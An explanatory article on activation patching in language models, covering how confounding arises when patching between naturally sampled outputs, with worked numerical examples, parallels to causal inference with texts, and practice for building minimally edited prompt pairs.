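# Confounding in causal interventions that compare naturally differing model outputs

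## How activation patching works and how its pairs are chosen

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a technique for finding which internal parts of a language model cause some feature of its output. A researcher runs the model on one text, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and copies them into a second run on a different text. If the second run's output then moves toward the first run's output, the copied numbers carried part of what made the two outputs differ. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

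Most patching experiments use two short texts that a researcher has written to differ by only a word or so. A newer kind compares two outputs that the model generated. These outputs differ in many ways at once, which can cause confounding, where the factor under study changes together with other factors that could produce the same result.

### How one prompt yields two answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used this model for a browser tool that lets non-experts run patching experiments. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each adjust it. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. The activations at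 a single position, one per layer, form the residual stream there, a running state that each layer reads from and adds to.

The two main parts of each layer are attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a change at one token can affect only that token and later ones.

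After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred passes, and researchers use "run" both for a single pass and for the whole series.

Chance enters when the software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how widely the picks spread. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the example of a toy vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to 87 percent, while doubling it lowers that probability to 45 percent and raises the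 least likely token's to 8 percent. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. The same seed and the same sequence of draws produce exactly the same numbers, while a new seed can lead to a different reply to the same prompt. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the variation, commercial services still return varying answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. One different token is enough to make two replies diverge, because every later token depends on it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that two completions of the same coding prompt may differ only in a variable name or may use entirely different algorithms.

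### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The experiment takes three runs. In the source run, the researcher gives the model "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. In the target run, the researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in" and records how strongly it favours "Rome" over "Paris". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of the MLP in one layer, with the value saved from the Louvre run. The model then recomputes everything downstream using the saved value. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers and positions and plot the results, because a single patch tests only one site in one pair of prompts.

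To put a number on the shift, the researcher needs a score. A common one is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Recovery is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

Suppose the score is −4 in the target run, +4 in the source run and +2 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means that it raised the score to the source run's level. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales logit differences this way. Values typically fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models assemble words from their pieces, applies the same fraction to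 the similarity between internal vectors.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other metrics. It cancels out anything that raises both answers equally, such as a component that favours city names in general, and it changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can make a damaging patch look partly successful. With the invented numbers above, a patch that only disrupted the computation, leaving the model with no preference between the two cities, would bring the score to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. If "Rome" fell and "Paris" never rose, the patch did damage and may have carried no information about the Louvre.

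### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

When a behaviour appears in one run but not the other, a researcher can patch in either direction. Copying an activation from the run with the behaviour into the run without it tests whether that activation is sufficient, in that setting, to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests necessity, because the behaviour disappears if the model needed the activation that the patch replaced. Researchers call the first direction "denoising" and the second "noising", names that come from experiments in which one prompt was a deliberately corrupted copy of the other.

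The two directions of patching are not symmetric, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two three-part circuits. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In the AND circuit, C switches on only if A and B are both on. In the OR circuit, C switches on if either one is on.

| Circuit | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because B is still off | Behaviour lost |
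| C = A OR B | Behaviour restored | No effect, because B is still on |

The same holds for B. Patching A and B one at a time in the restoring direction therefore gives each a recovery of 0 in the AND circuit and 1 in the OR circuit. Because the two recoveries don't add up to 1 in either circuit, recovery is a poor guide to each component's share of the credit, even though it looks like a percentage.

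Real models contain something like both arrangements. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by which direction of patching detected them. In the groups labelled AND, removing one connection did about as much harm as removing two, while in the OR groups removing one did little. On a task where the model must work out which of two people receives a gift, the OR groups almost always joined components with the same function, and the AND groups tended to join components with different functions.

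Redundancy of the OR kind makes causes easy to overlook. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one at a time finds no cause. For this reason, Mueller recommends testing in both directions. Some model components act as backups that become active only after another component fails. These backups tend to make up only part of the loss, about 70 percent in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so a patch that breaks the original component still has a visible effect.

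A successful restoration also needs careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", then a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Breaking the head, the neuron or the representation of either word stops the model from producing "Prize", but only the neuron brings it back when restored alone. The neuron's saved value already reflects the earlier computation, so a late activation can look sufficient even when most of the computation happened elsewhere.

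### Minimal pairs and natural pairs

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the source run and the target run, so the choice of texts determines what the experiment can find. Patching the Colosseum prompt with activations from its Italian translation points to where the model represents language, while using activations from the Louvre prompt points to where it represents the landmark. Components that detect a statement about a location behave alike in both English prompts, so patching between those prompts won't reveal them.

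For this reason, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two texts that are identical except for one small, chosen edit. Zhang and Nanda swap the key tokens for related ones of equal length, so that every position in one text has a counterpart in the other. In Mueller's example, changing "The manager" to "The managers" changes the correct next word from "is" to "are" while nearly everything else stays the same.

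A natural pair consists of two outputs that a model produced without anyone designing them to differ in only one chosen respect. Suppose someone asks a model twice why the Roman Empire fell in the west. The first answer is confident, with three sentences that attribute the fall to the Gothic invasions and give the year 476. The second is uncertain, with two paragraphs that also cover plague, debased coinage and disagreement among historians. A researcher wants to know which activations make the second answer uncertain, but the answers also differ in length, wording and the facts they cite.

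Doubtful and confident answers may well differ in accuracy too. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, but a set of doubtful answers would probably still contain more mistakes than a set of confident ones.

Researchers already patch between such outputs. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at temperature 0.7. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct answers and at least two hallucinated ones (containing made-up or false content). Akarlar then copied activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. At the best layer for each direction, patching from a hallucinated run spoiled a correct one in 87.5 percent of trials, while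 patching from a correct run repaired a hallucinated one in 33.3 percent.

Akarlar interprets the gap as a sign that hallucination is easy to fall into and hard to leave. That may be right, but the rates are imprecise. Each comes from 24 trials, and the same nominal setting (layer 20, first step after the answers split) gave a repair rate of 29.2 percent in one series and 12.5 percent in another. The comparison also needs a separate baseline for each direction. Unpatched reruns of these prompts were correct only 10.4 percent of the time, which is a fair baseline for repairs but not for spoiling. Because most unpatched reruns fail to give a correct answer anyway, a patch that merely disrupted the model could spoil many answers without carrying anything specific to hallucination.

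Researchers use pairs like these, even though minimal pairs are much tidier, mainly because the behaviours that worry people most tend to show up in long, free-form text. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* that earlier work on locating behaviours inside models relied on single tokens or short phrases, such as "As an AI" for a refusal. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has no such marker. It lies in what a reply praises and what it leaves out, over many sentences. The doubt in the second answer about Rome is spread out in the same way. Deleting "historians disagree" would still leave the plague, the coinage and the cautious verbs, and nobody knows which minimal edit would make the whole answer confident.

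Sankaranarayanan and colleagues combine a minimal edit to the prompt with natural outputs. They change one word ("Respond in verse" or "Respond in prose"), let the model write a full response to each version, and measure how far a patch raises the probability of one response relative to the other. This works if a known change to the prompt produces the behaviour. But the two answers about Rome came from the same prompt, so there is no word to change, and the researcher wants to explain why the model's answers differed.

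Open-ended outputs also don't fit the usual split into a clean run and a corrupted run. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes that standard patching from a corrupted run into a clean one is not well defined where no correct label exists, and proposes a "clean-to-clean" variant built on the model's own sampled response. Neither answer about Rome is a corrupted copy of the other. A researcher can still patch in both directions, adding doubt to the confident answer or removing it from the doubtful one, but the activations that carry the doubt may also carry the answer's length, its wording and any mention of the plague.

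## What a patch between two natural outputs can and cannot identify

Suppose a researcher copies an activation from the doubtful answer about Rome into the confident one, and the confident answer turns doubtful. We know the patch caused this change because the researcher replaced one activation and left the rest of the target run alone. But the researcher can't tell from this result which of the differences between the two answers was responsible.

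Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran an experiment that has both the strength and the weakness. They gave school arithmetic problems to two open models. The source prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the target prompt asked for only the answer. They then copied the state at one token of the written reasoning into the last position of the target prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. One of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, solved 8.7 percent of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6 percent when it reasoned first. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, but the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the model's layers, so there were many chances to succeed on each problem. Depending on the layer, 18 to 33 percent of individual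 patches succeeded.

The causal claim is well supported because the model and the target prompt stayed the same. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reuses the setup with a model that always picks the most probable token, so only the patched state can account for a new answer.

It is harder to say what the state carried. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that it held information for solving the problem, but it may instead have carried the source run's manner of answering, which was to write out steps. A model told not to reason will get more problems right if it starts reasoning anyway, even if the copied state held nothing about the problem. Both explanations fit the finding that patches from verbs and names tended to set off successful reasoning, while patches from numbers and operators tended to produce short answers that were rarely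 right. As a control, the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, and only 20.7 percent of those patches still worked. Most of the successes therefore needed something specific from the source run. But a random vector contains neither information for solving the problem nor the step-by-step manner, so this control doesn't show which of them the successful patches needed.

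### Texts as treatments

Political scientists face the same problem when they study how texts affect human readers. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), give the example of a campaign advertisement that attacks an opponent. A researcher wants to know whether the attack makes people less likely to vote, but can only deliver it as part of a text that has other properties too.

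Fong and Grimmer write Z for the feature of interest, which the researcher codes as present or absent by a fixed rule applied to the text alone. They write B for everything else in the text that affects the response, most of which the researcher has not measured. In the Rome example, Z is whether the answer is uncertain, and B includes its length, its wording and the causes it names. The effect of Z is then an average over the values of B:

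effect of Z = Σ over b of [average outcome with Z = 1 and B = b, minus average outcome with Z = 0 and B = b] × share of texts with B = b

Calculating this directly requires knowing B. The usual shortcut is the difference in means, which is the average response to texts with Z minus the average response to texts without it. Fong and Grimmer show that the shortcut gives the right answer under four assumptions:

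1. Each person's response depends only on the text that person read.
2. Who reads which text has nothing to do with how they would respond, and every text has some chance of reaching each reader.
3. Z and B together cover everything in the text that affects the average response, and each combination of features in B occurs both with and without Z. This last condition is overlap.
4. Either Z and B vary independently of each other across the texts, or B has no effect on the outcome.

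The first two assumptions are easily met in a language model, because separate runs don't influence each other and the researcher decides which run to patch. Natural pairs are most likely to violate overlap and the fourth assumption.

Fong and Grimmer illustrate the fourth with invented numbers. Z is whether an advertisement is negative, and B is whether it focuses on policy.

| Advertisement | Share of all advertisements | Turnout among its readers |
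|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points when the advertisement is not about policy and by 11 points when it is. Half of the advertisements are about policy, so the true effect is a drop of 8 points (−0.08). Readers of negative advertisements vote at a rate of 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.39 = 0.36, and other readers vote at a rate of ⅓ × 0.40 + ⅔ × 0.50 = 0.467. The difference in means is −0.107, which is larger in magnitude than the true effect.

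The extra 2.7 points arise because advertisements about policy are associated with higher turnout and make up two-thirds of the non-negative advertisements but only a quarter of the negative ones. If 60 percent of both kinds were about policy, both methods would give −0.086 from the same turnout figures.

This happens even though readers were assigned to advertisements at random, because random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike but not the advertisements. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty to the fact that researchers can usually randomize only whole texts, not the features inside them. In its example, two biographies of a candidate both mention military service, but one adds a dishonourable discharge. A researcher who codes only for military service would treat the two as the same.

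Aliasing occurs when Z changes together with another feature, so their effects cannot be told apart. Fong and Grimmer describe an experiment on whether appeals to ethnic identity get people to vote. The text with the appeal also urged readers to vote and reminded them of the month of the election, while the comparison text was about recycling. Measuring these extra differences would not help, because each was present in one text and absent from the other. Even without aliasing, an experiment with one text per condition gives only a local effect, which may not hold for other texts. Of the 29 survey experiments Fong and Grimmer checked in two leading political science journals, two-thirds were open to aliasing, and all but one used a single text per condition.

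A researcher also has to decide what belongs to Z. Fong and Grimmer advise against treating the tone of a negative advertisement as a separate factor, because the tone is part of what makes it negative. By the same logic, the cautious verbs in the doubtful answer about Rome are part of the doubt, but the mention of plague is separate. Length is less clear, since an uncertain writer needs more words to lay out the alternatives. Unlike most observational data, text contains everything that could confound the comparison, so a researcher who suspects that a feature is a confounder can measure it and, where there is overlap, adjust for it statistically.

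### Why new random seeds do not randomize the feature

Fong and Grimmer wrote about human readers, so applying their point to sampled outputs is an inference, not one of their results. A researcher who samples two hundred answers about Rome with independent seeds has drawn two hundred whole texts at random. Although the seeds are unrelated to the question, the uncertain and confident answers are not two arms of a randomized trial, because no seed adds doubt while leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. An answer that opens with "Historians still debate" is more likely to hedge later, and probably also more likely to list several causes and run long. How often the doubt (Z) and these other features (B) appear together therefore depends on the model's tendency to produce them together.

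In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched the written reasoning of trained models for phrases that predict a wrong answer. When OLMo2-1B, a small model, used one of these phrases while solving an arithmetic problem, its solution was right 24 percent of the time, against 44 percent otherwise. Of the 591 solutions containing "Let's recheck", 5.6 percent were correct. Wang and Chen don't conclude that rechecking does harm, because a model writes the phrase only when its reasoning has already reached a certain state, and that state may lead to the failure.

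One of their later results supports this reading. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on additional text that contained its own failure phrases, then repeated the rest of its training. Before the additional training, all 56 solutions containing "the inverse of A" were wrong. Afterwards, about half of 2,219 such solutions were right. The additional training changed much else in the model, so the result doesn't isolate the phrase's effect, but it does show that the phrase alone doesn't guarantee a wrong solution.

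### Three explanations for one patch effect

A small calculation shows how little a single patch between natural outputs reveals about Z. Suppose the score of an output is

score = aZ + bB + cZB

where Z and B are each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The number a is what Z adds by itself, b is what B adds by itself, and c is what they add only in combination. The source run has both features and the target run has neither. A patch that carries over both features raises the score from 0 to a + b + c.

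| a, b, c | Full patch | Add Z alone to the target | Remove Z alone from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| 4, 0, 0 | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| 0, 0, 4 | +4 | 0 | −4 |

The full patch has an effect of 4 and a recovery of 1 in every row, but the feature of interest accounts for a quarter of that effect in the top row and all of it in the middle row. In the bottom row, the feature has no effect unless B is also present. For example, hedging words might make an answer seem uncertain only if the answer also offers several rival causes.

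Collecting more pairs doesn't solve this if Z and B are both present in every source and both absent from every target. A thousand such pairs will give an average of 4 with a very small margin of error, but a, b and c will be as uncertain as before. Researchers could estimate all three using patches that carry Z alone, B alone, and both together, if they can build them.

The last two columns also show why an edit measures only a local effect. In the bottom row, adding Z to the target does not change the score, while removing it from the source lowers the score by the full 4. Both measurements are correct, but they describe the same feature in two different texts.

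Real models have a related kind of interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study how the effect of patching one component depends on what the rest of the model is doing. This interaction is between parts of the model, whereas c in the table is an interaction between features of the text. They measure it by running the source and the target, each with and without the component swapped. If restoring the component in the target doesn't change the measured output and breaking it in the source lowers that output by 4, the interaction is 4. They prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of text moves everything that bypasses the component, and how strongly the later layers curve between those points. When the two texts are nearly identical, the first two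 quantities are small, and so is the interaction.

The paper's measurements fit this. On a task where the prompts differ in one word, singular or plural, ranking attention heads by the effect of restoring them gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of breaking them, with a correlation of 0.996. On two tasks with less similar prompts, the correlation was about 0.51, and in larger versions of GPT-2 it fell as low as 0.10. Two free-form answers differ from each other much more than the prompts in any of these tasks do, so the interaction may well be larger for them, although the proof sets only an upper limit on its size.

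### Choosing pairs by their outcome

Researchers usually pair a natural output that shows a behaviour with one that doesn't, because two outputs with the same outcome leave no difference to explain. Akarlar, for example, sorted completions into correct and hallucinated ones by searching them for particular phrases. Selecting outputs by outcome also selects for every cause of that outcome, including causes the researcher hasn't thought of.

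Suppose an answer counts as uncertain if it has either of two features, Z or B. Each appears independently in half of all answers, so the four combinations are equally common, and three of them give an uncertain answer. B is present in two of those three and therefore occurs in two-thirds of uncertain answers and in no confident ones, even though it is independent of Z. The problem also arises with rare features. If each appeared in only a tenth of answers, B would still occur in 53 percent of the uncertain ones.

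In this example, B is the only cause of a third of the uncertain answers, so a patch from one of them could turn a confident answer uncertain without carrying Z. Keeping only the uncertain answers that contain Z doesn't remove the confound, because half of those also contain B and none of the confident answers do. Sorting also creates a spurious correlation within the uncertain group, where every answer without Z has B but only half of the answers with Z do. A researcher who looked only at uncertain answers might conclude that the model uses one feature in place of the other.

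Choosing pairs by Z and ignoring the outcome would remove this distortion. In the example, B would be equally common on both sides. Some pairs would show no difference in outcome, which would be useful evidence that Z doesn't always matter. But Z would still be confounded with any features that the model tends to produce together with it.

### What a late state already contains

The position of the patched state also matters, because a state near the end of a long answer can carry traces of anything earlier in it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely produce different states at the last token of a standard transformer. They found no two texts that shared a state in billions of comparisons across six models. In principle, a late state therefore identifies the whole text so far. However,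 their method for reconstructing the text needs the states at every position, and they leave open how to do it efficiently from the last state alone. A state can also contain information that the later layers never use.

The model certainly uses information about the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal states, on Qwen3.5-4B as it reasoned through puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the final answer, the probe identified it 18 percent of the time, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97 percent of the time, while the eventual answer was barely readable. A patch from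 a state like this may simply transfer the next word to the target run.

Other models can hold their answer for much longer. With a different model, task and probe, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models typically settle on a stable answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Any state from after that point may already hold the answer, so patching it in can succeed without revealing much about how the model reached that answer.

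Patching early reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Akarlar patched at the first step after the sampled runs split, when they differed by a single token. For a prompt such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", that token may already be the start of the answer. Patching at layer 0, where the state is still close to the token itself, repaired 6 of 24 hallucinated runs (25 percent), two fewer than at the best layer. Control patches from a correct run of another prompt, or from another hallucinated run of the same prompt, each repaired 12.5 percent. This suggests that the matching correct run contributed something the controls did not, though it could have been little more than the first word, and the difference from the other-prompt control was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

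A copied answer doesn't explain every successful patch. In the arithmetic experiments of Mehrafarin and colleagues, patches from the first quarter of LLaMA's reasoning worked 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for patches from the last quarter. The final answer had usually not appeared in the text that early, but the patches may still have led the model to reason in steps.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

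How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, and claims at each level need stronger evidence than claims at the level below.

The running example is refusal. If certain activations in a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may claim an association, that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim an effect of the intervention under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes might produce the same behaviour. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case,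 such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a signal in a model's internal states that was strongly associated with reasoning errors, but patching those states did not improve accuracy. Given one wrong solution and one right one, their probe assigned the higher error score to the wrong one about 95 percent of the time. They then copied states from correct solutions into new attempts at the same problems. Accuracy should have risen if the signal controlled the quality of the reasoning, but in a 3-billion-parameter model it fell from 65 percent to 35 percent. An equal blend of the copied and original states brought it to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The probe results are good evidence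 that it is diagnostic, but the patching doesn't establish that it is not causal. The blended patches made the model produce incoherent text, and an intervention that breaks the model can't show whether the signal would have mattered in a working one.

A patch between natural outputs gives interventional evidence about the copied state as a whole. The claim that *doubt* changed the answer is about an intervention on Z, and the patch supports it only if something rules out the other differences between the outputs. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about methods that learn concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, such a method can't recover either of them separately.

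Some counterfactuals are easier to test in language models than in people. A doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently, but a researcher can repeat a run with the patch as the only change and see what the model produces. This doesn't show what the doubtful answer would have been like without its doubt. To answer that, the researcher first has to specify whether the confident version would keep the same length, list of causes and mention of historians, and experiments on the model can't determine that choice.

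Papers often fail to distinguish these levels. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to be stronger than the evidence behind them. Typical causes were wording such as "encodes" and "the circuit". They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its results.

### Stating the assumptions

Economists usually state the assumptions under which their data would support a causal conclusion. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited 30 interpretability papers for the same practice and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Depending on how they settled disagreements between the two coders, 19 to 26 of the papers treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patch's effect, as enough to establish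 the cause.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, and an abstract rarely shows which sections a paper contains. Lin and Liu also examined ten papers in more depth, including their main text. They again found no such section, but six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part. One person coded those ten papers, and Lin and Liu had picked them deliberately, so they can't represent the field. In the larger audit, the two coders agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57 percent of cases. Papers on activation patching did better than most. Under the stricter rule, two of seven relied on a measure of success in this way. Lin and Liu credit earlier work on how patching can mislead.

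Lin and Liu propose that a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, give a test or possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge the worry that such sections could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty checklists. Listing assumptions doesn't make them true, but it gives critics specific claims to check.

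For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions that researchers often leave unstated: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the score captures the behaviour in question. These concern only the model or the score. Leaving out the texts is reasonable for a minimal pair, where the researcher has built them to differ in one respect. A study of natural pairs needs a fourth assumption, adapted from Fong and Grimmer, that apart from the feature of interest, no systematic difference between source and target affects the score. For the two answers about Rome, that would mean that their length, the plague and the coinage don't affect how uncertain the patched answer is.

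## Building minimally edited pairs and reading their results

Minimal pairs remove most of the confounding found in natural pairs, but their results depend heavily on which words the researcher chose to edit.

### From a feature to a set of pairs

Many studies use sentences about a gift, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To do so, it has to detect which name occurs twice and output the other one, so the repeated name is the feature of interest. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "Mary" the repeated name and "John" the right answer.

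The researcher must first define the feature precisely enough to say which tokens carry it. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models choose premises in logic problems, and edits the facts and the rules separately. Patching at an edited fact locates the attention heads that read the fact, while patching just before the model names a premise locates the heads that use the fact to choose that premise.

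The two texts also need the same number of tokens, and a name can be one token in one model and two in another. For *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore generated 40,000 gift sentences using only names that are a single token in every model they tested. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts in four ways, but in pretrained models they could patch only the prompts with replaced words or misspellings, because deleting words or inserting sentences shifts the position of every token that follows.

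Next, the researcher checks that the edit changes the model's behaviour. It may not, because models often answer correctly even when some words in the prompt are wrong, an ability Garg and Beck studied. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close nested brackets, kept an edited prompt only if the model scored the original answer below the new one. In the part of MIB about finding specific variables, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model gets either version of the prompt wrong.

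This check selects pairs by their outcome, but it doesn't add a confound within a pair, since the two texts still differ only by the edit. However, it limits the result to prompts where the edit works. If an edit flips the answer in 30 of 100 prompts, a patching result from those 30 provides little evidence about the other 70, so researchers should report how many pairs they discarded.

The researcher then patches either to restore the behaviour or to break it, depending on the question. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, each suits different situations, so a study that claims both sufficiency and necessity needs both. The patches should also cover positions beyond the edited word. In a ten-layer model that Garg and Beck trained on number sequences, patching a damaged position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the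 undamaged positions mattered more, because the model had already moved the information.

Finally, the researcher repeats the experiment with many templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names or numbers. MIB phrases each arithmetic problem in six ways, and its private test set of gift sentences uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends testing on held-out families of prompts and patching unrelated states as a control.

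### Replacing a word or adding noise

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of producing the second text, and their comparison has greatly influenced current practice. One way replaces the key word with a related one. The other, used in earlier work on factual recall, keeps the words but adds random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the model. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

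Their first experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, which answered 49 percent of them correctly. They altered the subject of each sentence, either by adding noise or by replacing it, then restored the original MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

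The second experiment used 500 gift sentences and GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the repeated name, either by adding noise or by replacing it, and then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The set of important heads differed between noise and replacement on every metric they used.

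They traced part of the disagreement to the "name movers", heads that copy the recipient's name to the output. In unaltered sentences, these heads put 58 percent of their attention on the recipient's name on average. Replacement swapped the roles of the two names but kept this pattern. Under noise, the heads put 26 percent of their attention on one name and 21 percent on the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers gave a recovery of 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise. The noise seems to have both removed the information and disrupted the mechanism.

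Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. Replacement gave a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic tasks. They recommend replacement whenever a suitable word exists, because the altered prompt is still ordinary text.

MIB made this a shared standard by fixing the edited counterpart of each example in advance, so every method uses the same contrast. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used the same inputs to compare ten submitted methods on models that were at least 75 percent accurate on the task.

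The MIB benchmark mainly evaluates circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour largely by themselves. Methods that used edited prompts generally found better circuits than methods that replaced activations with their average. For one search method on gift sentences in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.03 with edited prompts and 0.28 with averages, where 0 is best. However, MIB also scores circuits with edited prompts, which favours methods that used them in the search, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit. In that model, the same search method identified the true connections slightly better with averages (0.78) than with edited prompts (0.73), where 1 is perfect.

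### The contrast decides what a patch can find

A sentence can be edited in several ways, and each edit poses a different problem for the model. The table shows some edits to "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to".

| Edited beginning | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave | Which name is repeated, and where the recipient's name stands |
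| When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave | The two names on offer, and whether any name is repeated |
| When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave | All three names, and whether any name is repeated |

Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three main name movers with the first edit, but almost every variant of their method detected all three with the second. They suggest that the first edit traces the recipient's name or position, while the second shows where the model processes the names themselves.

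The third edit leaves the original answer with a probability of only 0.0005. A patch can hardly lower that further, so measuring probability misses the heads that suppress the right answer, but the logit difference still detects them.

Mueller and colleagues write that the "counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". For example, if the edit replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the recipient over a random name, which is narrower than producing the recipient.

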